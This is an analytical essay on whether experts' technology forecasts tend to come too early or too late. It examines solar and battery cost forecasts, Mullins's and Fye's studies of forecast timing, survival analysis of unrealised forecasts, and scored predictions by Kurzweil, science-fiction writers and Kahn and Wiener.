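When the team repeated the survey in 2020, the 140 respondents expected future costs about half as high as the 2015 group had. They may have revised their forecasts at a bad time. Western manufacturers raised turbine prices by nearly 30% in 2022 as raw materials became expensive, and battery cell prices rose by 20 to 30%, according to S&P Global (2023). These increases were much smaller than the earlier falls, but anyone who had extended the 2014–2019 trend by three years would have predicted lower costs too early.

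The most striking timing error comes from batteries. Hoekstra and Alkemade reanalysed 1,100 expert forecasts, and a curve through all of them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, 26 years after market prices reached about that level in 2024. No individual expert need have been 26 years off, because the curve mixes old forecasts with newer ones, which tended to be lower, and accounts for only about half of the variation among them. Potsdam Institute's *Plummeting prices for solar power and storage make global climate transition cheaper* offers a simpler comparison, reporting that batteries already cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour, well below what a paper from only two years earlier had predicted for 2030.

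### Why experts might underrate progress

People often blame such errors on forecasters treating exponential trends as straight lines. This explanation works for quantities that grow. Way and colleagues report that the energy produced from solar power grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. Suppose output starts at 100 units and rises to 144 in the first year. A forecaster who expects another 44 units every year will predict 320 units after five years, but 44% annual growth will produce 619. The forecaster would expect output to reach 619 almost seven years later than it does.

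But straight-line thinking about a falling cost leads to the opposite error. Suppose a cost falls from $100 to $80 in a year. A forecaster who expects it to keep falling by $20 a year will predict that it reaches zero after five years, but if it keeps falling by 20% a year, it will still be about $33. So straight-line thinking could explain why the IEA underestimated solar deployment, but not why so many people overestimated solar costs. They seem to have expected costs to level off. Most of the solar projections that Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues reviewed show little further decline after 2030.

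Epidemics, which also grow exponentially at first, don't support a general rule either. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that most experts' predictions of deaths and infections by the end of 2020 were too low. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts predicted worse outcomes than occurred. The experts' ranges were too narrow both times.

Reputation may also matter. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation more than being wrong along with everyone else. This pressure is the opposite of the promoter's incentive to name an early date, and it probably affects government advisers more than people who need investors. It can't be the whole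 explanation, because Curtright and colleagues reported the solar experts' answers anonymously and the experts still gave low odds.

The possibility of alternative routes weakens the chain argument for later dates and is also a reason to expect earlier ones. The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that critics tend to pick one method, find the step most likely to fail and conclude that the goal is far away. But if five independent routes each have a 20% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An expert who considers only the route they know best will say 20%. The essay's examples include the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of making material for an atomic bomb at once because each looked so difficult.

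The calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If all five need the same missing part, and all would work once someone supplied it, the chance of success may be no better than 20%. The essay allows for this, and for goals that the laws of physics rule out. Deciding what counts as a separate route takes some judgement, and a forecaster who wants a high number can always list more routes.

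The solar survey partly tests this argument. No more than two of the 18 experts gave any single technology a better-than-even chance of reaching $0.30 by 2030, but seven thought it more likely than not that at least one technology would. So they had considered alternatives, and doing so raised their estimates. Their larger mistake was about the technology that already existed. Curtright and colleagues thought that getting below $1 would probably take a new class of devices, but ordinary silicon modules did it. The argument could still apply within silicon manufacturing, where there were many separate ways to save money, such as slicing the silicon thinner. But then it is a better explanation of why Wright's law works than of what experts overlooked.

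### Subsidies and hindsight

The most common objection is that governments made these technologies cheap, and that experts asked about technology can't be blamed for failing to predict politics. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* points out that baseline projections assume existing policies will continue, while policies became steadily more favourable to renewable energy. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, goes further in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), which attributes the fall in solar module prices to China's coming to dominate module manufacturing with the help of subsidies.

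This is a good excuse for a forecast that explicitly assumed no new policies. It is a weaker excuse for the IEA and climate-model scenarios that assumed strong policies and were still too slow, or for the solar experts who considered a tenfold increase in deployment. Policy and technology are also hard to separate. Ekins and Zenghelis (2021), in *The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability*, argue that the cost of a low-carbon economy depends on decisions made along the way, because early support leads to innovation that makes later support cheaper. Models that leave out this effect will overstate the cost.

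The cause of the error in solar forecasts matters mainly when applying the lesson to other technologies. If subsidies caused most of it, rather than engineering progress, there is little reason to move forecasts earlier for a technology without government support. Solar, wind and batteries also benefited from many of the same policies in the same years, so their forecast errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

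Hindsight is the more serious problem. People study solar forecasts so often partly because solar did so well. Way and colleagues divide technologies into two groups, and in the larger one, which includes fossil fuels, costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has sometimes become more expensive. Forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture have tended to be too early. Nagy and colleagues tested a broader sample of 62 technologies, but each needed at least ten years of cost and production data, which excludes anything that failed quickly.

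A forecaster would therefore need to know in advance which technologies will keep getting cheaper, and experts may help with that even if their cost forecasts are poor. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs.

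## The view that errors fall evenly on both sides

Driverless cars and solar panels are well known partly because the forecasts for them were so wrong, so they don't represent technology forecasts in general. Two studies used a fairer test by collecting forecasts from many fields, finding out when each event happened and counting the errors in each direction. Both concluded that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late.

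That is plausible enough. Salesmanship and overlooked obstacles make dates too early, caution and overlooked alternatives make them too late, and over many forecasts the two might roughly cancel. (They might also cancel only in the total, if some fields lean one way and some the other.)

### Two large samples

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method and time horizon, affected its accuracy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team could verify the outcomes of 310 forecasts, and an extension for the US Department of Defense in 2012 raised the number to 1,055.

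Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. Only method and horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts predicted the most events that came about, but quantitative methods were more accurate about the date, so the team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

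Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, carried out the 2018 follow-up on horizons of ten years or more. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the grant-maker chose this team because its method was particularly transparent. The study started with 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. One contained no forecasts of its own. The team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16, rejected eight as too vague to score, and established the outcomes of 435. It then excluded 12 outliers with errors of more than 23 years, which left 423.

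Mullins plotted the signed errors against the forecast horizon, found them spread about evenly around zero, and concluded that long-term forecasts are not biased in either direction. But only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology. Slightly more were about population, and most of the rest were about the economy, energy or natural resources.

The table gives the signed errors by method. It omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, but the bottom row includes them.

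| Method | Forecasts analysed | With a timing error | Without one | Average error (years) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 58 | 19 | 39 | −6.3 | −6 |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | 64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Models | 108 | 63 | 45 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 11 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 26 | +0.6 | +1.75 |
| All seven methods | 423 | 236 | 187 | −1.0 | – |

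The overall average of −1.0 years is calculated from the figures for each method. Its standard error would be a little over half a year if the forecasts were independent. They aren't, because they come from only 16 documents, so the real uncertainty is larger and the true average could easily be zero.

Some of the evenness comes from the scoring rules. In 1964, experts predicted that the world's birth rate would still be falling in 1984. It was, so the team scored the forecast's error as zero. If the birth rate had stopped falling, the team would not have looked for another date, and would not have assigned the forecast a timing error. Forecasts that something will continue can therefore only add zeros to the sample.

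The two studies are also less independent than they look. They share an author and a method, and one NASA report that supplied 37 of the 435 forecasts was already in the 2012 extension.

### One survey from 1964

Expert surveys are the exception in the table. Their average error is −6.3 years, with a standard error of about 2.4, so among the events that happened, the experts' predicted dates were clearly too late on average.

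However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins verified came from Gordon and Helmer's early Delphi survey for RAND. It had 82 respondents, of whom about half had no connection with RAND and six were from Europe. The expert row therefore reflects one group of people, surveyed at the height of the space race, rather than experts in general.

The way the team dated the forecasts also makes these experts' predictions look later than they were. Many of the RAND forecasts describe what the world would be like in 1984 or 2000. One was that a universal system of relay satellites would be improving worldwide communication in 1984. Intelsat, an international satellite operator, achieved global coverage in 1969, so the team recorded an error of −15 years. But a system that began in 1969 and was still running in 1984 fits the forecast. If the experts meant "by 1984", they may have expected it much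 sooner.

In another case, the team dated the event to before the forecast. The experts expected "personality-control drugs" to be in wide use in 1984. The team took this to mean mood stabilisers and recorded an error of −23 because France had registered lithium in 1961. A forecast made in 1964 for 1984 can't be more than 20 years too late, so the team must have misread what the experts meant. Without this forecast, the average error would be −5.3.

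### Forecasts without a timing error

A more serious problem is that only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts count towards the average. Mullins left the other 39 out of the timing analysis, which covers only events that had happened.

Leaving out these forecasts would do little harm if they resembled the rest. But the team was checking in 2015–18 for events that the experts had expected by 1984 or 2000. If a forecast's date has passed without the event, the forecast cannot have been too late. Either it was too early, by a still unknown number of years, or the event will never happen. Leaving out such forecasts therefore removes none of the errors where experts predicted too late, only errors on the other side.

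Scoring forecasts before their dates arrive has the opposite effect. Any event that has already happened came sooner than predicted, so all the measurable errors are negative. The 29 Japanese life science topics that came about ahead of their dates are an example.

Here are some of the RAND forecasts, with the dates that Mullins and colleagues found for them.

| Forecast | Date forecast | What happened | Timing error |
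|---|---|---|---|
| Universal satellite relay system | 1984 | 1969 | −15 |
| Automated libraries that aid research | 1984 | 1971 | −13 |
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1984 | 1979 | −5 |
| Primitive artificial life in the laboratory | 2000 | 2010 | +10 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | Not by 2017 | More than +33 |
| Crewed flight past Mars | 1984 | Not by 2017 | More than +33 |
| Fusion as a source of energy | 2000 | Not by 2017 | More than +17 |
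| People on Mars | 2000 | Not by 2017 | More than +17 |

The published average of −6.3 includes the first four rows but none of the last four. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that the panel had been too cautious, even though it expected a Moon base by 1984.

The median would change sign if 26 of the 39 forecasts were too early. Among the 19 forecasts with timing errors, the positive errors add up to about 36 years and none is larger than 10, so at least four of the 19 were too early. Another 26 would bring the total to at least 30 of the 58 forecasts, which would be enough to make the median positive.

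The data in the appendices confirm that at least 20 of the 39 events had still not happened. Eight of these were forecast for 1984 and were at least 31 years overdue. The other 12 were forecast for 2000 and were at least 16 years overdue. Adding the four makes 24 forecasts that were too early, more than the 15 that could have been on time or too late. The median forecast would be too early if just six of the remaining 19 events had also not happened. If none of the 39 has happened, the median forecast was probably more than 15 years too early, whereas the table shows it as six years too late.

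That is a large reversal, but the 20 confirmed cases aren't all independent. Eight are about space and three are about shooting down nuclear missiles. Much of the space group probably failed because governments lost interest in sending people further after the Moon landings. An expert in 1964 who misjudged how long the space race would last would have got all of those dates wrong.

Some of the 20 have probably come true since the team last checked. The experts expected medicine to correct hereditary defects by 2000, but the team found no approved treatment as of 2018. Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023, which would make the forecast about 23 years too early. The experts also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which the team took to mean machines that can start and finish complex tasks without being told to. Today's AI agents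 arguably qualify, which would make that forecast about 25 years too early. Forecasts like these add large positive timing errors to the record once they come true.

The unrealised forecasts also conflict with the earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen. In the follow-up, 33% of the expert forecasts had come true, compared with 59% of the forecasts made by other methods. The RAND survey's long horizons, 20 or 36 years, and its focus on space and weapons may each explain some of the difference. One survey is not enough to overturn the earlier result.

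### The rest of the sample

The same gap affects the whole study, since 187 of the 423 forecasts have no measured timing error. If all 187 were too early, the even split would disappear.

But many of these forecasts can't usefully be called too early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast in 1979 that France's working-age population would not change between 1990 and 2000. It grew slightly, and it is hard to say in what year the forecast would have been right. A US government report of 1980 forecast that the death rate in North America, Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand would rise to 10.5 per thousand people in 2000. The rate fell instead and did not reach that level at any time up to 2015. Calling this forecast too early would imply that the death rate was rising towards that level.

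Other missing forecasts were clearly too early. The same US report put Mexico's population in 2000 at 131 million, but the country still had fewer people than that in 2018. NASA forecast in 1975 that by 2000 a life-support system that recycled everything could keep large crews alive in space. This was still not possible in 2017. Missing technology forecasts are generally more likely to be too early than missing economic ones, because a machine that nobody has built yet may still be built, whereas the average growth rate of the 1990s can't change now.

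So the even split is fairly good evidence about events that happened, but weak evidence about forecasts in general. The 2013 result probably has the same weakness, because the follow-up took its statistical tests from the earlier work. Open Philanthropy found the results of the study it funded "difficult to learn from".

### The excluded outliers

Mullins lists the 12 outliers and gives the size of each error but not its sign. Subtracting the dates shows that nine were too late and three too early. Putting all 12 back would move the overall average from −1.0 to about −1.8 years, which looks like evidence that excluding them hid a tendency to predict too late.

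Most of that shift comes from forecasts that don't belong in the sample. In five of the nine cases that were too late, the event happened before the forecast was made. The RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, and the team matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942. In another case, US forecasters expected Japan's farmland to shrink to 5.1 million hectares by 2000. It was already at that level in 1969 by the World Bank's figures, 11 years before the forecast, but the forecasters had used different figures.

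Without these five, the outliers are four forecasts that were too late and three that were too early, and the overall average is −1.1. Excluding the outliers therefore made little difference to the direction of the average error, but it slightly reduced the apparent scatter, since all seven were wrong by 25 years or more.

### Survival analysis

Medical researchers often face the same problem of missing dates. When a trial ends, some patients are still alive, so nobody knows how long they will survive. Leaving them out would make the treatment look much worse than it is, because only the patients who died would count. Survival analysis keeps them in and uses the fact that each lived at least until the end of the trial.

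The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to forecasts, it estimates what share of events are still to come a given number of years after their forecast dates. At each timing error in the data, it takes the forecasts whose events had not yet happened and that the scorer was still following, and works out what fraction of those events happened at that point:

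share still to come = product of (1 − events at this point ÷ forecasts still being followed)

Suppose someone scores six forecasts. Three of the events have happened, with timing errors of −5, +2 and +6 years. The other three had not happened when the scorer last looked, 3, 8 and 12 years after their forecast dates. If the scorer drops those three, the median error is +2 years.

The Kaplan–Meier calculation starts with all six. At −5, one event in six happens. At +2, one of the remaining five happens. The forecast that the scorer last checked at +3 then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happened to it later, but it has already counted in the first two steps. At +6, one of the remaining three events happens:

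(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3) = 0.44

The share still to come falls from 67% to 44% at +6, so the estimated median is six years too early instead of two.

None of the 19 timing errors in the RAND forecasts is above +10. If the other 39 events had not happened when the team last checked, and every check came more than ten years after the forecast date, all 39 stay in the calculation until the last of the 19 events has happened. At that point 39 of the 58 events, or 67%, are still to come. Because this share never falls to half, the method gives no median. The median is later than the last check, and finding it would take more years of checking.

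This method works only if forecasts with short follow-up are otherwise like the rest. That is doubtful here because the team could follow forecasts for 1984 for 16 years longer than forecasts for 2000, and the experts presumably gave the later date to things they thought were harder.

Some events will also never happen. The team reports that developers largely abandoned the teaching machines of the early 1960s later in the decade, and nobody may ever run a commercial service that carries passengers around the world by ballistic rocket. The Kaplan–Meier method can accommodate such events, because the share still to come stops falling, but it doesn't distinguish an event that will never happen from one that is very late. The difference matters when correcting a forecast, because a late event should have been given a later date, while an event that never comes should have been given a lower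 probability of happening at all.

### Would moving the dates have helped?

Suppose a reader in 1964 had known that the RAND experts would be six years too late on average about the events that came true. Moving every date six years earlier would have improved many of the forecasts about satellites, libraries and population. It would also have added six years to the errors of all 20 confirmed unrealised forecasts, such as the Moon base, which would have moved to 1978. The reader could not have corrected only the dates of events that would come true, because nobody knew which those were.

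Moving the dates ten years later would not have worked well either. All 20 confirmed unrealised forecasts would still have been too early. At least ten of the 19 forecasts with timing errors were already six or more years too late, and they would have been ten years further off.

Some of the forecast events happened well ahead of time and others are decades overdue, so no single shift in the dates would correct them all. Under the 30% rule, only 17% of the expert forecasts were successes, slightly below the 21% that Mullins calculated for a random guess, though the difference could be chance. People who think errors are evenly split usually advise leaving the dates alone and widening the ranges, which would have served a reader of these forecasts better than shifting the dates in either direction. But the ranges would have had to extend much further after the forecast date than before it.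 For a forecast of 1984, the range would have had to run from the late 1960s to past 2017, with a good chance that the event would not happen even then.

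## The view that the record cannot settle the question

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains why Open Philanthropy learned little from that study or the few others like it. Most of the reasons concern whether old forecasts were accurate, but some also make it hard to tell whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

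### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, what became the internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so the date the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. The forecast was about right if thousands are enough, but too early if it takes billions, because the internet didn't reach that many people until this century.

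Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. In 1967 forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 or over, so the team had to do some guessing. Guesses like this add random error, but there's no obvious reason they should make forecasts look consistently too early or too late.

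Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they gave each a 50% chance and a bad one if they gave each 90%. The missing probabilities also affect whether forecasts look too early or too late. Suppose a cautious forecaster writes "by 2000" only when 90% sure. If the forecaster judges well, nine events in ten will happen before 2000, and a scorer who treats 2000 as the forecaster's best guess will wrongly conclude that the dates were too late.

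A high hit rate may mean only that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To judge difficulty, a scorer needs to know how well a simple method, such as extending the past trend, would have done, and that comparison is rarely available. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, as did Mullins, but Muehlhauser finds those comparisons unconvincing. This is a reason not to give much weight to the finding that the RAND experts did slightly worse than chance.

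Few forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who ran or paid for the most prominent long-range studies later checked their accuracy. Berkeley Lab, which followed up on its wind survey, is an exception. Forecasters who don't expect anyone to check their forecasts have nothing to lose by giving whatever date suits a sponsor.

Finally, the old forecasts may have little to do with the ones people now care about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts which party would control a country's legislature two elections later. Muehlhauser isn't sure whether such questions are harder or easier than the ones a grant-maker faces, since majorities change often while some grants rely on stable long-run trends. It is similarly unclear whether Moon bases and birth rates were harder or easier to forecast than AI is.

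### Forecasts that something will happen "by" a date

One of Muehlhauser's examples of a clearly worded forecast, made in 1975, is that a satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000. A scorer who marks forecasts only as true or false would mark this one true whether satellites first did so in 1976 or 1999, and false only if the forecast date was too early.

Suppose someone forecasts that each of ten events will happen by 2000, and five happen in 1980 and five in 2020. The forecast date is 20 years too late for half the events and 20 years too early for the other half, so the errors balance. But a scorer would count five successes and five failures, and the forecast date was too early in every failure. A reader who studied only the failures would wrongly move all the forecaster's dates later. Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions have the opposite defect, because they can be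 wrong only by being too late.

True-or-false scoring hides forecasts that were too late. Taking the difference between the forecast and actual dates, as Mullins did, doesn't fully solve this. A forecaster who writes "by" a date may expect the event much sooner, as the RAND experts perhaps did with relay satellites, so this method can make a forecast look too late when it wasn't.

Only forecasters can fix this problem. Some of the 1964 forecasts gave a range of dates, such as reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and an event can come before or after such a range. But Muehlhauser also lists the weather example among the vague forecasts, because nobody said how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable.

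### Technologies that nobody forecast

In an earlier essay, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression, based on wide reading rather than a count, that educated opinion nearly always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. He thought futurists do much better on that but often expect things too soon. A list of dated forecasts would probably show only the futurists' error, because people who think something is impossible rarely publish a date for it.

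One reader replied that the worst failures of futurism are the things it missed altogether, such as home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another answered that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like a search engine. But a story isn't meant as a serious prediction, and the pulp magazines printed so many stories that a reader can find one to fit almost any invention.

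A missed technology is like a forecast that was too late by an unknown number of years, just as an unrealised forecast was too early by an unknown number. Scorers can count the unrealised forecasts because they are on the list, but to count missed technologies they would have to decide with hindsight what forecasters should have mentioned. Survival analysis can't correct for missed technologies because they never entered the data. Studies of published forecasts therefore probably understate how often people were too slow to see something coming.

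Technologies that no expert foresaw matter less to a reader who already has an expert's date and wants to know whether to move it. The answer depends on how experts' past dates compare with what happened, and experts gave no dates for technologies they hadn't thought of. These missed technologies are better evidence for the general claim that people underrate progress than for correcting any particular forecast.

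### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Different people can also score the same forecasts very differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks that information technology improves exponentially, described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them at least essentially correct, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. In an earlier self-assessment, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in the top two categories.

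For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. He allowed two extra years for the predictions to come true, but told the graders to interpret each statement as a reader in 1999 would have and not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

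A still stricter grader worked from Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and accepted only four of the 59 that seemed possible to judge, or 7%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the list includes many predictions for 2019, which did worse with other graders too. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) cites a second volunteer assessment that rated 52% of the 2019 predictions flatly false.

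Much of the disagreement was about how to read the predictions' wording. One prediction for 2009 begins "Cables are disappearing" and says that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard use short-distance wireless links. Kurzweil marked it correct because it didn't say cables would already be gone. Armstrong, who graded ten predictions himself before recruiting the volunteers, called it weakly true because wireless devices had spread, though his own office was full of cables. The strictest grader marked it wrong because cables hadn't come close to disappearing even by 2022, which would make the forecast at least 13 years too early rather than on time.

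Kurzweil could be generous in grading his own predictions even when their wording was clear. He predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In 2010 he admitted that they didn't, but he still marked the prediction partially correct because dictation software had recently become popular on phones.

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be in use, mainly for long journeys, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions. One of the volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though intelligent roads had not arrived.

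None of these scores shows whether Kurzweil tended to predict too early or too late. They all measure whether a description of 2009 was true, so they have the same defect as "by" dates. Kurzweil thought the 12 "essentially correct" predictions would come true within a year or two, so even by his own account they were slightly too early. But nobody checked how many of his successful predictions had come true long before 2009.

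### Three science-fiction writers

People who doubt long-range forecasting often say that the futurists we remember are the ones who happened to be right. To avoid this problem, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored what it found. The table covers the predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years.

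| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous group | Correct, counting that group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages and thinks the record looks fine for people who were guessing casually. To him, Asimov's record looks impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky admits that no benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. For the same reason, he finds it hard to interpret the 76% accuracy that another study reported for military forecasts.

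Karnofsky also disagrees with Muehlhauser about *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener's book of forecasts. A later review judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were at least 90% sure of their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks being right nearly half the time about interesting questions is still worth something. That may be good enough for his purpose, which is to find out whether anyone can say anything useful about the distant future.

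Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers the scores by three to nine percentage points, so critics of this reading don't change the picture much by objecting that a near miss is still a miss. Their stronger objection is that some of the "correct" predictions hardly predict anything. Arb accepted a statement that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, which nothing could have proved false. Critics also doubt Karnofsky's argument that today's forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust because forecasters spend longer on them and state probabilities. A precise probability only hides the uncertainty, in their view, if the key number in the model is a guess.

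Readers also disputed individual scores, sometimes in ways that would change the direction of an error. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. Arb marked this wrong because the passage imagines an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein seemed to mean travel for ordinary people. On that reading, his prediction is already more than 27 years too early. But one reader took him to mean any space travel, and people reached orbit in 1961, well within his limit.

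Most of the other predictions have no measurable timing error because their writers gave no clear date. Arb generally assigned these predictions the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Those estimates are good enough for sorting predictions into near and distant, but a timing error calculated from them would be meaningless. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were about technical capability, difficult and definitely dated.

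### Forecasts that are easier to score

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by naming a date, giving a probability and settling the rules for judging before anyone knows the outcome. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They negotiated elaborate rules for running the test. Kurzweil says his vision of the future would still be essentially correct if a computer first passed in 2033, but he accepts that Kapor would win the money.

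One bet can't show whether experts tend to predict too early or too late, but many probability forecasts can, even if nobody records when each event happened. Suppose experts give each of 100 technologies a probability of existing by 2030, and the average is 40%. If the experts have no tendency either way, about 40 of the technologies should exist by then. If 60 do, the experts' predictions were too late, and if only 20 do, they were too early.

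This test counts every question, whether the event came long before 2030 or still hasn't come, so it avoids both the defect of "by" dates and the problem of unrealised forecasts. It doesn't measure the error in years, although asking about several dates for each technology would help. It also omits technologies that nobody thought to ask about. And if one cause, such as a funding cut, delays 30 of the technologies at once, a result of 20 could be bad luck rather than bias in the forecasts.

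Muehlhauser thinks Tetlock's two large projects come closest to the right design. In the first, Expert Political Judgment, experts chose between answers that covered every possible outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock knew how well random guesses would do. The horizons ran from one to 25 years, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock and colleagues published more evidence on the long-range forecasts in 2023. In the later Good Judgment Project, most horizons were one to six months. The first project's questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, so even a clear bias in the answers might not carry over to technology.

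In 2019 Muehlhauser knew of no study that had scored a large and varied collection of forecasts at least ten years ahead while avoiding the defects on his list. He did not count studies of a single narrow field, or of quantities with a long statistical record, as varied. That excludes the surveys of solar and wind experts, which otherwise do well because they asked about definite years and measurable costs. Those experts expected cheap power too late, and neither vague wording nor harsh grading can explain the error. A sceptic can fairly reply that both technologies were already on sale when the experts answered, so their errors are weak evidence about forecasts of when something not yet built will arrive.

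## Whether the kind of technology and the horizon decide the direction

Solar power became cheap sooner than experts expected, but driverless taxis have spread more slowly than their promoters promised. Experts may predict some technologies too late and others too early, and the even split that Fye and Mullins found could be an average of these opposite biases. The horizon might matter too. According to a popular saying, people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. If either the kind of technology or the horizon predicted the direction of the error, a reader could correct individual forecasts even though no single correction suits all of them.

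### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel which of them had happened. Fewer than half had, but about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with half or less in each of the other eight fields. Those fields included materials, transport, health, defence and aerospace, according to a Bell Labs summary.

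Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant a good prediction that hadn't come true yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is strict, because a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 by one would average 2.125 and fail. About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

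Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could see the trend and extend it. But these percentages are hit rates, so they don't show the direction of the errors. The economist John Kay thinks the errors ran in opposite directions. Someone who projected the past pace of change in 1966, he argues, would have expected far more progress than occurred in materials, transport, drugs and daily life, as Kahn and Wiener did, and too little only in electronics. But Kay is giving an impression of the period and doesn't compare dates.

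Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts were much too early as a whole, judging by a rough estimate of how confident the two were. They followed these with 25 "less likely" forecasts, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the first hundred more than 83%, and probably 90% or more. At 90%, about 90 of the innovations should have arrived by 2000, but only about 45 did.

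The computing forecasts did nearly as well as Kahn and Wiener expected. Fields had only 11 forecasts on average, so the difference between 80% and 90% is about one forecast. The list shows that forecasts in most fields were too early and those in computing mostly weren't, but it contains no evidence that the computing forecasts were too late. That evidence would have to come from the dates when they came true, or from innovations that Kahn and Wiener left out. They may also have chosen easier targets in computing. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts on the same hundred innovations at the time, so it's hard to know which ones would have surprised those experts.

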